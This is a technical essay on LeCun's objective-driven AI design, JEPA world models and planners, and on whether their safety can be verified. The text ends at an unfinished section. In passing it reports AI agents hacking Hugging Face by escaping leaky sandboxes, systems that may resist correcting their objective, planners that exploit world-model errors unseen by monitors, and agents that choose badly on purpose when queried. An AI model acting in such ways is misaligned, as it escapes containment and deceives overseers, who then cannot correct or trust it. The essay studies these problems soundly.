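# Building and verifying controllable, goal-directed AI before human-level capability

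## What the proposed architectures are and what is being asked

An objective-driven AI system searches through possible courses of action, predicts where each would lead, and carries out the one whose predicted outcome scores best against a written objective. The best-known advocate of this design is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and spent 12 years as chief AI scientist at Meta. LeCun holds that such systems would be controllable and safe because of how engineers build them, whereas today's chatbots depend on training to behave well. Some researchers who doubt that conclusion still like the design, because its separate objective and predictor give them something definite to test or prove theorems about.

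The dispute is over whether the design delivers the control LeCun expects, and whether anyone can establish that before AI reaches human-level capability. Human-level capability here means performance that matches skilled people across most tasks, and LeCun includes physical skills in that standard. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) compared machines with a ten-year-old who clears the dinner table and a teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours.

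### Six modules and a planning rule

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), a position paper posted on the public research site OpenReview, sets out a design with six modules.

- Perception turns sensor signals into a latent state, a learned list of numbers that represents the situation.
- The world model predicts the next state from the current state and an action.
- The cost module computes the cost function, a formula that scores a state with a single number, where lower is better. One part, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired. The other part is the critic, a trained network that estimates the costs lying further ahead.
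- The actor proposes sequences of actions and looks for a cheap one. The search procedure it runs is the planner.
- Short-term memory stores states and their costs, and the critic learns from these records.
- The configurator sets up the other five for the task at hand, partly by adjusting how much each term in the cost function weighs.

The planner's job fits on one line. Given the present state s₀, choose the actions that minimise the summed cost of the states they should lead to:

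$$\min_{a_1,\ldots,a_T}\; C(s_1)+C(s_2)+\cdots+C(s_T),\qquad s_t=\mathrm{Pred}(s_{t-1},a_t)$$

Here C is the cost function, Pred is the world model and T is the number of steps the planner looks ahead. Each prediction is the input to the next, so the planner can score a long sequence of actions before taking any of them. Control engineers have worked with such predictors since the 1950s and call the method model-predictive control. LeCun's change is to have the system learn its predictor, and part of its cost function, from data.

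In lectures after the paper, LeCun instead split the cost function by purpose. A task objective measures how far a predicted state is from the goal. Guardrails are cost terms or constraints meant to exclude harmful plans whatever the task, and they apply to every state in the plan, not just the last one.

### One cycle of a hospital robot

Suppose a robot has to carry a lunch tray down a hospital corridor to a patient's bed. The robot is six metres from the patient's door, and at each step it can drive two metres or wait. A man with a drip stand is crossing its path. The task term adds one penalty point for every metre still to go, and a guardrail adds fifty whenever the robot is within half a metre of a person in the corridor.

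Perception encodes the scene, and the actor proposes two plans of three steps each. If the robot drives straight on, the world model predicts remaining distances of four, two and zero metres, which add six points. It also predicts that the robot will brush past the man in the first step, which adds 50 more, for a total of 56. If the robot waits one step and then drives, the remaining distances are six, four and two metres, the man is gone by the time the robot moves, and the total is 12. The planner keeps the second plan. The critic matters because this plan ends before the robot reaches the bed. It might add a penalty if the plan ends where the robot will soon block a trolley.

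The robot then carries out only the first action, the wait. It stores the states and costs in memory, looks at the corridor again and plans from the beginning. If a nurse has come out of a side room, the robot takes that into account in the next plan.

Real corridors are less predictable, and LeCun's proposal allows for some of this. The man may stop or turn back, so the world model can generate several possible futures, and the planner can minimise either the average cost or the worst one. With three possible developments at each step, there are 59,049 futures after ten steps, and the search has to discard most of them without examining them. Long errands also need plans at several levels, from "reach the ward" at the top to wheel movements at the bottom. In 2022 LeCun called such hierarchical planning "a largely unsolved problem".

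Planning at every step is slow, so the system can train a second network to imitate the planner's choices and later act directly from that network. In this reactive mode, it uses neither the world model nor the cost function, so a robot could swerve without first checking the move against its guardrails. The guardrails influence the swerve only through the checked plans that the network learned to imitate.

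### Why LeCun expects control by design

A language model, by contrast, produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Each token depends on the text so far and on billions of numbers set during training. Developers first train the model to predict text, then fine-tune it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, people rate the model's answers, and developers adjust the numbers to make the preferred kinds of answers more likely. A developer who dislikes some behaviour can retrain the model or reword its instructions, but the running system contains no separate formula for its goal that an engineer could read and edit.

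In *Learning Abstractions*, an interview for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun said that developers can fine-tune models for common questions, but the possible questions are endless, and sooner or later someone asks one that is unlike anything in the training data.

LeCun argues for objective-driven systems, which choose every deliberate action by minimising an objective. The guardrails are part of that objective, and learning cannot alter them. The system therefore scores each plan against the guardrails when it acts, even in a situation that nobody foresaw. Fine-tuning, he argues, can make bad output rarer but does not add such a check.

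LeCun has also offered a more mathematical argument against language models, which has not held up well. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. At an error rate of one per cent, that gives 37 per cent for 100 tokens and less than one per cent for 500. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and that later tokens cannot repair earlier mistakes. In the Harvard lecture, LeCun still listed reasoning, planning and mathematics among the things these models do poorly. Two years later, LeCun (2026) began *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, by asking why AI that writes code and wins the International Mathematical Olympiad cannot clear a dinner table.

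The argument about checking plans at run time is the better one, though it covers less than it first appears to. Engineers can specify how the modules connect, but training determines what the perception module, the world model and the critic compute. When the guardrail adds a fifty-point penalty for being close to a person, it relies on one trained network to detect the person and another to predict where the person will be. Some guardrails would probably need training themselves. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at MIT, LeCun (2023) sketched a chatbot with guardrail modules for factuality and toxicity, but nobody knows how to write toxicity as a formula over a list of numbers. The lecture also listed "Learning Cost Modules" among the problems to solve.

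The contrast with language models is also less sharp than the lectures suggest. LeCun said in the 2026 interview that "There's no search in a pure LLM", but allowed that some systems generate many candidate answers and have a second network pick the best, which he regards as a primitive form of search. A system trained only to act may also have a world model. *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (Nayebi, 2026) describes a result that Richens and colleagues published in 2025: an agent that performs well enough on every goal in a sufficiently rich family of multi-step tasks must contain a good estimate of how its surroundings respond to actions, whether or not anyone built one in. The theorem covers agents with deterministic policies that can observe their surroundings fully. Chatbots do not fit that description, so the theorem does not establish whether any particular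 language model has a world model. It does suggest that a world model may arise in any sufficiently capable agent, and that LeCun's design is distinctive because it combines explicit search with an objective kept separate from the predictor, where people can find it.

### From the 2023 slides to AMI Labs

The wording of LeCun's safety claims has changed over the years, and the changes affect what he is promising. In his July 2023 MIT slides, he wrote that an objective-driven dialogue system would need no RLHF, that minimising costs "gives guarantees" and that guardrail objectives "can make them safe". By March 2024, in a lecture at Harvard, he was using the slogan "By design, not by fine-tuning" to describe systems that are controllable and safe. Both lectures defined guardrails as "Immutable objective terms that ensure safety". He made the strongest claim in an interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun*,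 where he said that a system with hard-wired objectives "by construction" cannot produce an output that violates the guardrails. He used the slogan again in a Paris talk, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* discusses and which closely matches one he gave in New York in April 2025.

LeCun told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). His new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), was "not yet three months old" when it announced its first funding on 10 March 2026 (Bloomberg, *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding*, 2026). It had raised 1.03 billion dollars, and its *Official launch* (2026) listed offices in Paris, New York, Montreal and Singapore. LeCun is chairman, and Alexandre LeBrun, an AI entrepreneur, is chief executive. Cathay Capital's *Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) is Enabling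 the Next AI Revolution* (2026) put the company's value at 3.5 billion dollars before the investment.

AMI Labs says on its website that it aims to build systems that understand the real world, have persistent memory, can reason and plan, and "are controllable and safe". It describes planning "subject to safety guardrails" and lists industrial process control, robotics and healthcare among its intended markets, so the robot with the tray is a realistic example. Neither the website nor the launch notice uses the phrase "by design, not by fine-tuning". LeCun also described guardrail objectives more modestly at Brown in April 2026, saying that they "implement safety constraints", than he had two years earlier, when he said that they ensured safety.

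AMI Labs has publicly committed itself to an aim, which is weaker than stating that a bad output is impossible by construction. The trimmed slogan doesn't show that the company has retreated, though. Companies trim slogans for many reasons, and the description of French Tech Journal's podcast interview *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs* says LeCun calls language models "intrinsically unsafe".

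### Four claims inside "controllable and safe"

Much of the disagreement about this design comes from running together four claims that can be true or false separately:

1. The system pursues the objective that its engineers wrote.
2. People can change that objective.
3. The objective is a good one.
4. Someone can show all of this before deployment.

LeCun's architecture most strongly supports the claim that the system pursues its written objective, because its planner is designed to pursue it. But the planner minimises predicted rather than actual cost. If the world model wrongly predicts that the man with the drip stand will stand still, the plan with the lowest predicted cost can lead the robot into a collision. LeCun's 2023 list of unsolved problems included planning with inaccurate world models and preventing bad plans where predictions are uncertain.

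When a nurse redirects the tray to another bed, the configurator adjusts the task term of the objective. LeCun called the configurator "the most mysterious" module and left open how it should learn to break a task into subgoals. In the 2022 paper, he wanted the intrinsic cost closed to learning and to "external modifications" so that the system could not drift toward bad behaviour. This would stop a vandal from tampering with the cost, but it would also stop the hospital from correcting a guardrail that the engineers had set wrongly. In the 2026 interview, LeCun expects people to remain the boss of AI systems that outperform them, but he does not give a mechanism that would make a system accept a correction its current objective scores as a loss.

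The engineers write the objective, and the planner cannot check whether it is good. The half-metre guardrail worked well in the corridor, but if the engineers extend it to the patient's room, it adds a fifty-point penalty for handing the patient the tray. The plan with the lowest total penalty may then be to stop short of the bed and leave the lunch undelivered. LeCun told TIME that designing guardrails is not as hard as people have made out, because it resembles designing laws for people. The comparison is partly fair, but people also rely on a good deal of unwritten understanding when they follow a law, while the planner has only the formula and whatever the trained networks supply. A better planner does not correct a bad objective, and it can do more damage because it pursues that objective more reliably.

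LeCun made nearly the same observation about other people's systems in the autumn of 2026. Asked about a series of incidents with rogue AI agents, including one in July when OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, he said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed poor oversight and leaky sandboxes, the enclosed environments meant to keep the agents away from outside systems.

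In the 2023 slides, LeCun proposed to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI to act as people intend, through "trial and error and testing in sand-boxed systems". This is a reasonable engineering approach, but it makes the safety of the trials depend on the same kind of enclosure that he says failed in 2026. It also fits poorly with the slogan, because if construction alone assured safety, the trials would only confirm it. Since so much of the system is learned, much of the evidence for its safety before deployment has to come from the trials.

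### What the other proposals add

Other researchers have tried to fill the gaps in LeCun's design. Control engineers add a safety filter, a separate program that checks each action just before the machine executes it and substitutes a safe one if necessary, however the planner chose it. Stuart Russell and colleagues developed assistance games, in which the robot is uncertain what people want instead of having a fixed objective, so a nurse reaching for the stop button gives it evidence that its plan is wrong. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, founded the organisation LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build an honest AI that can serve as a guardrail for other systems, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* The guaranteed safe AI programme calls for a mathematical description of the system's surroundings, a precise statement of what must not happen there, and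 a proof connecting the two that a small trusted program can check.

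## How the system learns to predict the results of its actions

The guardrail on the hospital robot can penalise only the collisions that the world model predicts. LeCun's preferred way to train that model is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which learns from video by predicting latent states instead of pixels. A network that must predict every pixel of the next frame spends much of its capacity on details that are unpredictable and that a robot rarely needs, such as the position of every leaf on a tree. A JEPA can leave out such details, which makes it efficient but also creates a safety problem, because the basic training method does not specify which details the network must keep.

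### Two encoders and a predictor

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a model of this kind at Meta on more than a million hours of internet video. One training step goes like this:

1. The training software hides parts of a short clip.
2. An encoder, the network that turns images into latent states, processes what is left.
3. A second encoder processes the whole clip, and its output serves as the answer key.
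4. A predictor receives the first encoder's output and the positions of the gaps, and estimates what the second encoder produced there.
5. The software computes the loss, which is the total difference between the estimate and the answer, and adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to reduce it.

If both encoders map every clip to the same point, the predictor is always right and the loss is zero, but a corridor with a man in it has the same latent state as an empty one. Researchers call this failure "collapse." To prevent it, Assran and colleagues set the second encoder's weights to a slow-moving average of the first encoder's weights, rather than letting the loss adjust them directly.

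That works in practice, but the procedure does not in general minimise any well-defined quantity, as Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues note in *LeWorldModel* (2026), so it is hard to prove anything about it. Their own model, LeWM, uses one encoder for both jobs and adds a second term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert \hat z_{t+1}-z_{t+1}\rVert^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z)$$

The first term measures the difference between the predicted next latent state and the actual one. The second, SIGReg, compares the distribution of latent states across many frames with a Gaussian (a bell curve) equally wide in every direction. It projects the states onto 1,024 random directions and tests how closely each projection follows a bell curve. If the states collapse to a single point, they fail every test. Only the weight λ needs real tuning, whereas the closest earlier method, PLDM, had seven loss terms. LeWM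 has 15 million parameters and trains on a single graphics processor in a few hours.

SIGReg makes latent states differ from one another, but it does not ensure that they differ in ways that matter to a person in the corridor.

### Adding actions

Internet video shows what happened but does not record which commands caused it. Assran and colleagues therefore froze their encoder and trained a new predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on under 62 hours of video of a table-top robot arm operated remotely by people. Seven numbers describe the gripper's position, orientation and opening in each frame, and an action is the change in those numbers over the next quarter of a second. The predictor receives the latent states and actions so far and estimates the next latent state. During training it also predicts from its own output, which reduces the build-up of errors over several steps.

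The recordings included failed attempts and had no task or reward labels. A world model can learn from a failed grasp as well as from a successful one, because both show the result of an action.

An operator sets a task by giving the robot a photograph of the desired result. The encoder turns the photograph into a latent state, and the planner looks for actions whose predicted outcome is closest to that state. LeWM plans in the same way but learns its encoder and predictor together from recorded actions. In both cases, the cost function measures only the distance to the goal. These experiments tested the task term of LeCun's design and included no guardrail to protect people nearby.

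### Success rates so far

Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2-AC on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded actions without planning. The figures below are averages over the two laboratories, with ten trials per task in each.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup / a box | 65% / 25% | 15% / 0% |
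| Move while holding a cup / a box | 75% / 75% | 15% / 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup / a box | 80% / 65% | 15% / 10% |

The samples are small, and the robot scored higher on pick-and-place than on grasping alone, even though pick-and-place includes a grasp. In the timed comparison, the robot looked only one action ahead and took 16 seconds to choose each action. The researchers also helped it by providing two intermediate photographs as well as the final one for pick-and-place, and by trying several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked.

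LeWM plans in under a second, looking ahead five predictions, which cover 25 simulator steps. In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) measured success rates of 94 per cent on Push-T, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, and 72 per cent on moving a cube with a simulated arm. A network that only imitated recorded actions did better on the cube task, at 84 per cent.

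On longer tasks, prediction errors compound and the number of possible plans grows. *H-JEPA* (2026) addresses this with several levels of prediction, where the upper levels predict in longer steps and the lower ones handle fine control. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) trained the world model together with a network that suggests promising actions, which raised success on long tasks to 46.2 per cent, from 10.9 per cent for earlier JEPAs. *RoboJEPA* (2026) dropped the intermediate photographs and gave real robots only the final goal image. Larger models succeeded more often, and success generally fell on harder tasks.

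*Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026) tested planning on six tasks with a real robot arm, including opening a drawer with a cup in the way. Planning with V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in 24 of 120 trials. The new system, RS-JEPA, succeeded in 26 at first and 64 after 360 practice episodes, in which it learned which subgoals the arm could reach. This is a large gain for one method, but RS-JEPA still failed in almost half the trials.

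### Changes that break the models

The stable-worldmodel tests also changed the colours, sizes and shapes in Push-T. On one version of the task, LeWM succeeded 51 per cent of the time with nothing changed, 12 per cent with a new pusher colour and 6 per cent with a new background colour. PLDM's success rate fell about as much. DINO-WM, which uses an image encoder trained on a much broader collection of pictures, started at only 20 per cent and fell less.

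A monitor that tried to detect these failures from prediction error alone, the gap between what the model predicted and what the camera then showed, would miss many of them. Maes and colleagues found that the errors in successful and failed plans largely overlapped. In the LeWorldModel experiments, LeWM's error jumped when an object teleported but did not rise significantly when an object changed colour, which is the kind of change that makes its plans fail.

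Other results are more encouraging. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) trained the same small predictor on top of several frozen video encoders and planned with each in a simulated manipulation environment. With V-JEPA encoders, the planner still worked on corrupted and partly blocked images, and it kept about nine tenths of its success rate on a task left out of training. It completed 5 of 40 episodes of that task with VideoPrism and none with VideoMAEv2. *Flow-JEPA* (2026) changed how the predictor computes future states and raised the average success rate under irrelevant visual changes from 67 to 86 per cent. Brittleness therefore seems to depend a lot on the encoder and the training method, and engineers can reduce it. None of these tests measured whether the robot avoided harm.

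### What a JEPA provably recovers

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) gives the best theoretical result so far. LeJEPA is trained like LeWM but without the predictor. Training pulls the latent states of successive observations together while keeping their overall distribution Gaussian. Suppose the true state of the world is a list of N numbers, z, and a camera turns them into images in some unknown way. Under the theorem's assumptions, the encoder with the lowest possible loss outputs Qz, where Q is a rotation or reflection, so it recovers the true variables apart from the choice of axes.

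The proof depends on how quickly different features change. Let ρ be the correlation between a true variable now and the same variable a moment later. If the encoder outputs the variable itself, successive outputs also correlate at ρ. If it outputs a quadratic distortion of the variable, they correlate at ρ², and for a cubic distortion they correlate at ρ³. When ρ is 0.9, these correlations are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. Any distortion makes successive outputs less alike and raises the loss.

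The assumptions are demanding:

- The true variables are independent of one another, and so are their changes.
- Each variable has a Gaussian distribution that stays the same over time.
- At each step, every variable shrinks by the same factor ρ and gains fresh Gaussian noise.
- The encoder outputs exactly N numbers, and training finds the true optimum.
- No agent is acting on the world.

The researchers checked the proofs in the proof assistant Lean, assuming some standard background results. They also proved that, among worlds with independent variables, a stable distribution and additive noise, the guarantee holds only for Gaussian ones. Another theorem covers near-optimal encoders, but it still assumes a Gaussian world.

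Hospital corridors don't meet these conditions, because a nurse and the trolley she is pushing move together, and walls limit their positions. The guarantee failed even for a simulated arm with two joints. A linear readout of the latent state explained 95 per cent of the variation in the joint angles when Klindt and colleagues sampled those angles from a Gaussian. But when they used recordings of the arm pursuing goals, the true angles never explained more than half of the variation in the latent state.

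Another theorem in the paper shows that if the encoder recovers the state up to a rotation, and that rotation leaves the cost unchanged, the best plan in latent space is also the best plan in the world. Distance to a goal qualifies as such a cost because it stays the same when the state and the goal are rotated together. The half-metre guardrail doesn't qualify because it depends on the positions of the robot and one person, which a rotation can mix with the other variables in the scene. Engineers would need labelled examples to find the right axes before they could apply the guardrail. *DSReg* (2026) tries to remove that step by recovering each variable separately.

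The number of latent dimensions also matters. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) observes that when the latent state has far more dimensions than the world, a Gaussian shape does not determine which of them carry the true state. When it has too few, it leaves out part of the world. In a test with eight true variables, Klindt and colleagues found that a smaller encoder recovered as many as it had room for and lost most of the rest, though they leave open which ones it keeps.

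### Enough for the task, but not for safety

Suppose a child is standing half hidden behind a linen trolley as the robot comes down the corridor. The child takes up a small patch of the image, and little of the training video showed anything similar. Learning to encode such a child would barely have reduced the average training loss, so the encoder may give this corridor the same latent state as one with only a trolley.

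*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey, describes this as a difference between task sufficiency and safety sufficiency. A latent state is sufficient for the task if it merges only situations in which the same actions serve the task equally well. To be sufficient for safety, it must also separate any two situations where the same action is safe in one and dangerous in the other. The robot's latent state is sufficient for the task, because the tray reaches the bed in both corridors, but it is not sufficient for safety. Increasing the guardrail's penalty does not help, because any formula computed from the latent state gives the same answer for both corridors.

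Wang and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical robot that loses track of a hidden obstacle, but there is experimental evidence for the underlying mechanism. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) trained LeWM, which reached 98 per cent on Push-T, on a set of scenes called SLIM, where the moving parts fill little of the image. It succeeded in 3 of 1,200 trials. When the researchers added a training task in which a small network had to infer the robot's action from two successive latent states, success rose to about 35 per cent.

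The repair makes the encoder keep information about whatever the robot's own actions change. A child standing behind a trolley is unaffected by those actions until the robot hits the trolley, so the repair does not make the encoder keep information about the child before then.

In the cube task, LeWorldModel (LeWM) lost information about the angle of the gripper. Maes and colleagues trained small networks to estimate physical quantities from the model's latent state. The estimates of gripper position had a correlation of 0.998 with the true values, but the estimates of its angle had a correlation of only 0.21. The figure for angle was 0.92 with DINO-WM, so the information was present in the images. The angle matters little for placing a cube, but it would matter a great deal if the gripper were holding a long tray next to a patient's head.

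Engineers can run the same kind of readout test for hazards before deployment, or choose a larger latent state (V-JEPA 2 uses about 360,000 numbers per frame, compared with LeWM's 192). They can also connect the guardrail to a separate person detector that works directly on the camera image. The detector would give the child's current position, but the planner would still need a prediction of where the child will be in two seconds.

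### World models inside other agents

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) presents the theorem mentioned earlier that any sufficiently capable agent must contain a world model. The theorem assumes that the agent observes the full state of the world and follows a deterministic policy (a fixed rule that turns the history and the current goal into an action). It also assumes that the world has a finite number of states, fixed transition probabilities and a route from every state to every other. For every goal made of up to n successive subgoals, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance.

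The policy alone then determines an estimate P̂ of the probability P that a given action in one state leads to another. The error has a limit:

$$\left|\hat P-P\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof extracts the estimate from the agent's choices. An investigator might tell a robot to push a sticky door many times and use its first move to commit to one of two goals: the door opens at most 30 times, or it opens more than 30 times. A competent agent commits to the likelier goal, so the investigator can vary the threshold to narrow down the probability that the door opens when pushed.

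Suppose an agent achieves 90 per cent of the best possible success rate on goals with up to 50 subgoals. For an event with a probability of one half, the error is at most 0.11. For an event with a probability of one in a thousand, the error can be as large as 0.0067, nearly seven times the probability. Such an agent could be very good at its job without having learned that the event can happen. The guarantee is therefore weakest for rare hazards, such as the child stepping out from behind the trolley.

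Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not contain a world model. They argue that an agent with goals that take several steps cannot avoid learning one. An explicit world model therefore differs only in that engineers know where it is, so they can log its predictions, test it separately and replace it without retraining everything else. Richens and colleagues also see their theorem as a reason to build the model explicitly.

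People could in principle inspect a model recovered from an agent's behaviour, and Richens and colleagues suggest using such models to check agents that have no explicit one. In a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions, their method recovered the transition probabilities with low average error, even though the agent failed completely at some goals. If an agent acts nearly optimally according to its own beliefs, the method recovers those beliefs, including the mistaken ones, which a safety inspector would most want to see.

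The method is still far from practical for a hospital robot. The investigator has to list the states in advance and query the agent about each transition, and the theorem does not cover environments the robot can only partly observe, such as places where a trolley can hide a child. The estimate also assumes that the agent chooses competently, which would be false of an agent that deliberately chose badly when queried. An explicit JEPA is easier to query because engineers can enter any action and get a prediction back. However, the prediction is a list of unlabelled numbers, and engineers need other trained networks to tell whether the predicted scene contains a child.

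## How the planner chooses actions, and how it exploits errors in the model

The world model predicts where one sequence of actions would lead, and the planner chooses which sequences to try. The planner cannot try them all. In Push-T, the simulated block-pushing task, a plan of 25 actions is a list of 50 numbers, so the planner samples some plans, compares their predicted costs and concentrates on the promising ones. This search finds good plans, but it also tends to select plans whose outcomes the world model predicts incorrectly.

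### The cross-entropy method

A common choice of planner for learned world models is the cross-entropy method (CEM), which starts with random plans and keeps sampling new ones that resemble the best so far. Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, give the settings that DINO-WM uses on Push-T:

1. Give each number in the plan its own bell curve.
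2. Draw 300 plans from these curves.
3. Run every plan through the world model and compute its cost.
4. Keep the 30 plans with the lowest predicted cost.
5. Reset the mean and width of each curve to match those 30 plans.
6. Go back to step 2, and stop after 30 iterations and 9,000 predicted plans.
7. Execute the mean of the final curves, look at the scene again and plan afresh.

In the hospital corridor, the first 300 plans would include a lot of aimless swerving. Those that happen to wait for the man with the drip stand avoid the fifty-point penalty, so most of the 30 plans kept begin with a wait, and so do most plans in the next batch. Systems differ in how much of the final plan they execute before observing again. LeCun's design executes one action, while the DINO-WM tests execute the whole plan and allow up to three plans per task. MPPI (model predictive path integral control), a method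 closely related to CEM, averages all the sampled plans instead of keeping only the best 30, and gives more weight to those that score better.

Gradient-based planners start from one plan and improve it. Because the world model is a neural network, they can calculate how a small change to each action would change the predicted cost, then adjust all the actions to lower it. This is efficient, but it can stop at a plan that no small change improves, even when a very different plan would be better. Tree search suits games, where a player chooses among separate moves. It builds a tree of moves and replies and explores the promising branches more deeply. Where a branch stops, it uses a learned estimate of who is winning, which does the same job as the critic in LeCun's design.

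### Why search finds errors

Suppose a planner compares N plans that would all really cost the same amount, c. The world model predicts a cost of c + eᵢ for plan i, where the errors eᵢ are independent and follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation s. The planner chooses the lowest prediction, which here means the plan with the most negative error. Let Φ(x) be the probability that a standard bell-curve draw falls below x. All N draws fall below x with probability Φ(x)ᴺ, so the expected size of the winner's error is

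$$m_N\,s,\qquad m_N=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\mathrm{d}\!\left[\Phi(x)^N\right]$$

This is about 1.5s for 10 plans, 3.2s for 1,000 and 3.9s for 10,000. If every plan's true penalty is 12 points and s is 2, the plan that looks best out of 10,000 will appear to have a penalty of about 4. The model's average error is still zero, so an engineer who tested it on randomly chosen plans would find no bias.

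The same selection favors plans whose guardrail violations the world model fails to predict. In the corridor example, driving straight on incurs 6 penalty points plus 50 for brushing past the man, while waiting incurs 12. Suppose the model misses the collision in one out of every 1,000 plans that drive straight on. Among 10,000 such plans, about ten will avoid the 50-point penalty, and the planner will prefer them to waiting because they total only 6 points each.

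Real plans also differ in true cost. If true costs vary with standard deviation τ, then on average a share τ²/(τ² + s²) of any predicted difference between two plans is real, and the rest is error. Early in a CEM search the plans are varied, so τ is large and the predictions are a good guide. As the search narrows to similar plans, τ shrinks and error makes up more of each predicted difference. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured the real share on Wall, a simulated task in which an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. The share averaged 85 per cent at iteration 10 and 44 per cent at iteration 20.

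The assumption that errors are independent often fails. Nearly identical plans tend to have nearly identical errors, which makes the selection effect smaller. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the winner's expected error is multiplied by √(1 − r). With 10,000 plans and r = 0.9, it drops from 3.9s to 1.2s.

Shared errors can also make planning much worse. Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to mislabelled training data, in which the agent moves two units per unit of action in the video frames but only one in the recorded positions. The model learned both rates and underestimates by half how far an action changes the position. The same mistake applies to every large action, so the planner did not need a lucky sample to exploit it. CEM samples each new batch around the best-scoring plans from the previous one, so it can keep moving towards plans that exploit the mistake.

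### When a longer search gives a worse plan

A program that adjusts an image until a classifier is confident it shows a cat can produce a mosaic of coloured blocks. Researchers call such an image an adversarial example. Tian and colleagues used the term for plans that the world model predicts will reach the goal but that fail when executed. To find these plans, they ran each planner once per problem and executed its current plan in a simulator after every iteration. Most benchmarks execute only the final plan.

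In the Wall environment, CEM with DINO-WM solved 56 per cent of 148 problems after 11 iterations, 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60, while the predicted cost of its plans kept falling. The planner had found working plans and then replaced them with plans that failed but had a lower predicted cost.

Tian and colleagues define a planner's adversarial rate as the share of the problems it solved at some iteration that its final plan failed to solve. Across 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, the rate ranged from zero to 68 per cent. It was at least 14 per cent in seven combinations and at most 8 per cent in the other six. Model exploitation is therefore common in these systems but far from universal, and a simulator can show which planners are affected.

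Recognising a single bad plan is harder. Tian and colleagues tried several scores computed from the model's own predictions, including the predicted cost and the distance from the predicted end state to the nearest training example. The best score ranked a failing plan as more suspicious than a working one 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. On Wall, the predicted end states of all but one of the adversarial plans were as close to the training data as a real frame, so a safety monitor that inspected those predicted futures would have found nothing unusual.

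### Failures of the search and failures of the model

When a robot fails, engineers need to know whether to fix the planner or the world model. Yin and colleagues call a failure a search error if some other planner could have avoided it with the same model, cost function and number of predictions. Otherwise it is a model error. Nobody can test every possible planner, but testing one better planner under the same conditions gives a minimum number of search errors, because every failure it avoids is a search error.

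They designed that planner around how the models receive actions. DINO-WM takes actions in blocks of five, and in the Push-T training data 79 per cent of the variation is in the average action of each block. Ordinary CEM draws the five actions independently, so they partly cancel out, and only a fifth of the variation it explores is in the averages. The new planner draws one action per block and repeats it five times. Over 1,188 episodes with three world models, it cut failures from 135 to 61, so search error caused at least 55 per cent of the original failures (at least 38 per cent at 95 per cent confidence). On Wall, the new planner removed 11 of DINO-WM's 13 failures, whereas switching to a newer predictor removed two.

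Despite these numbers, the world models may still be at fault. Yin and colleagues also count it as a search error when a planner chooses a plan that the model overrates, if another planner would have avoided it. The official test on Wall also stops the search after ten iterations, just before Tian and colleagues saw the plans start to get worse.

Yin and colleagues observed model exploitation directly in a planner that executes the single plan with the lowest predicted cost, whereas CEM executes an average of many good plans. On 24 Push-T tasks with repeated actions, CEM solved 21, with a median predicted cost of 0.075 and a median actual cost of 0.081. The single-plan planner solved six, with a predicted cost of 0.132 and an actual cost of 0.535. More than a third of its planned movements lay outside the range of the training data, compared with under one per cent for CEM. Averaging seems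 to cancel some of the model errors that made each plan look good.

Lee, Lee and Choi (2026), in *Stuck in Place*, found a different kind of failure, in which the robot stops making progress. They studied a gradient-based planner that executes one group of actions at a time and starts each new search from the unused part of the old plan. In 12 of 15 pushing settings, at least 96 per cent of failures were stalls, in which the block being pushed hardly moved for ten planning steps. In the four settings they analysed most closely, the model kept predicting progress after every group of actions, while the actual progress was zero.

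The stall continues because the agent moves out and back, leaving the scene unchanged, so the planner starts from almost the same plan and finds almost the same answer. With CEM, which draws new plans, the agent kept moving, but the block still stayed in place in at least 90 per cent of failures. A new search did not help much because the model ranked the plans wrongly. Lee and colleagues used the model to score a set of simple plans at the stalled states. Some of these plans would have succeeded, but the model never ranked a successful one above staying put.

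This appears to contradict Yin and colleagues, who attribute most failures to the search. However, the tests used different models and planners, and the disagreement is smaller on pushing tasks. They could attribute only 34 per cent of Push-T failures to the search, compared with 74 per cent of failures on the two navigation tasks.

### What the remedies achieve

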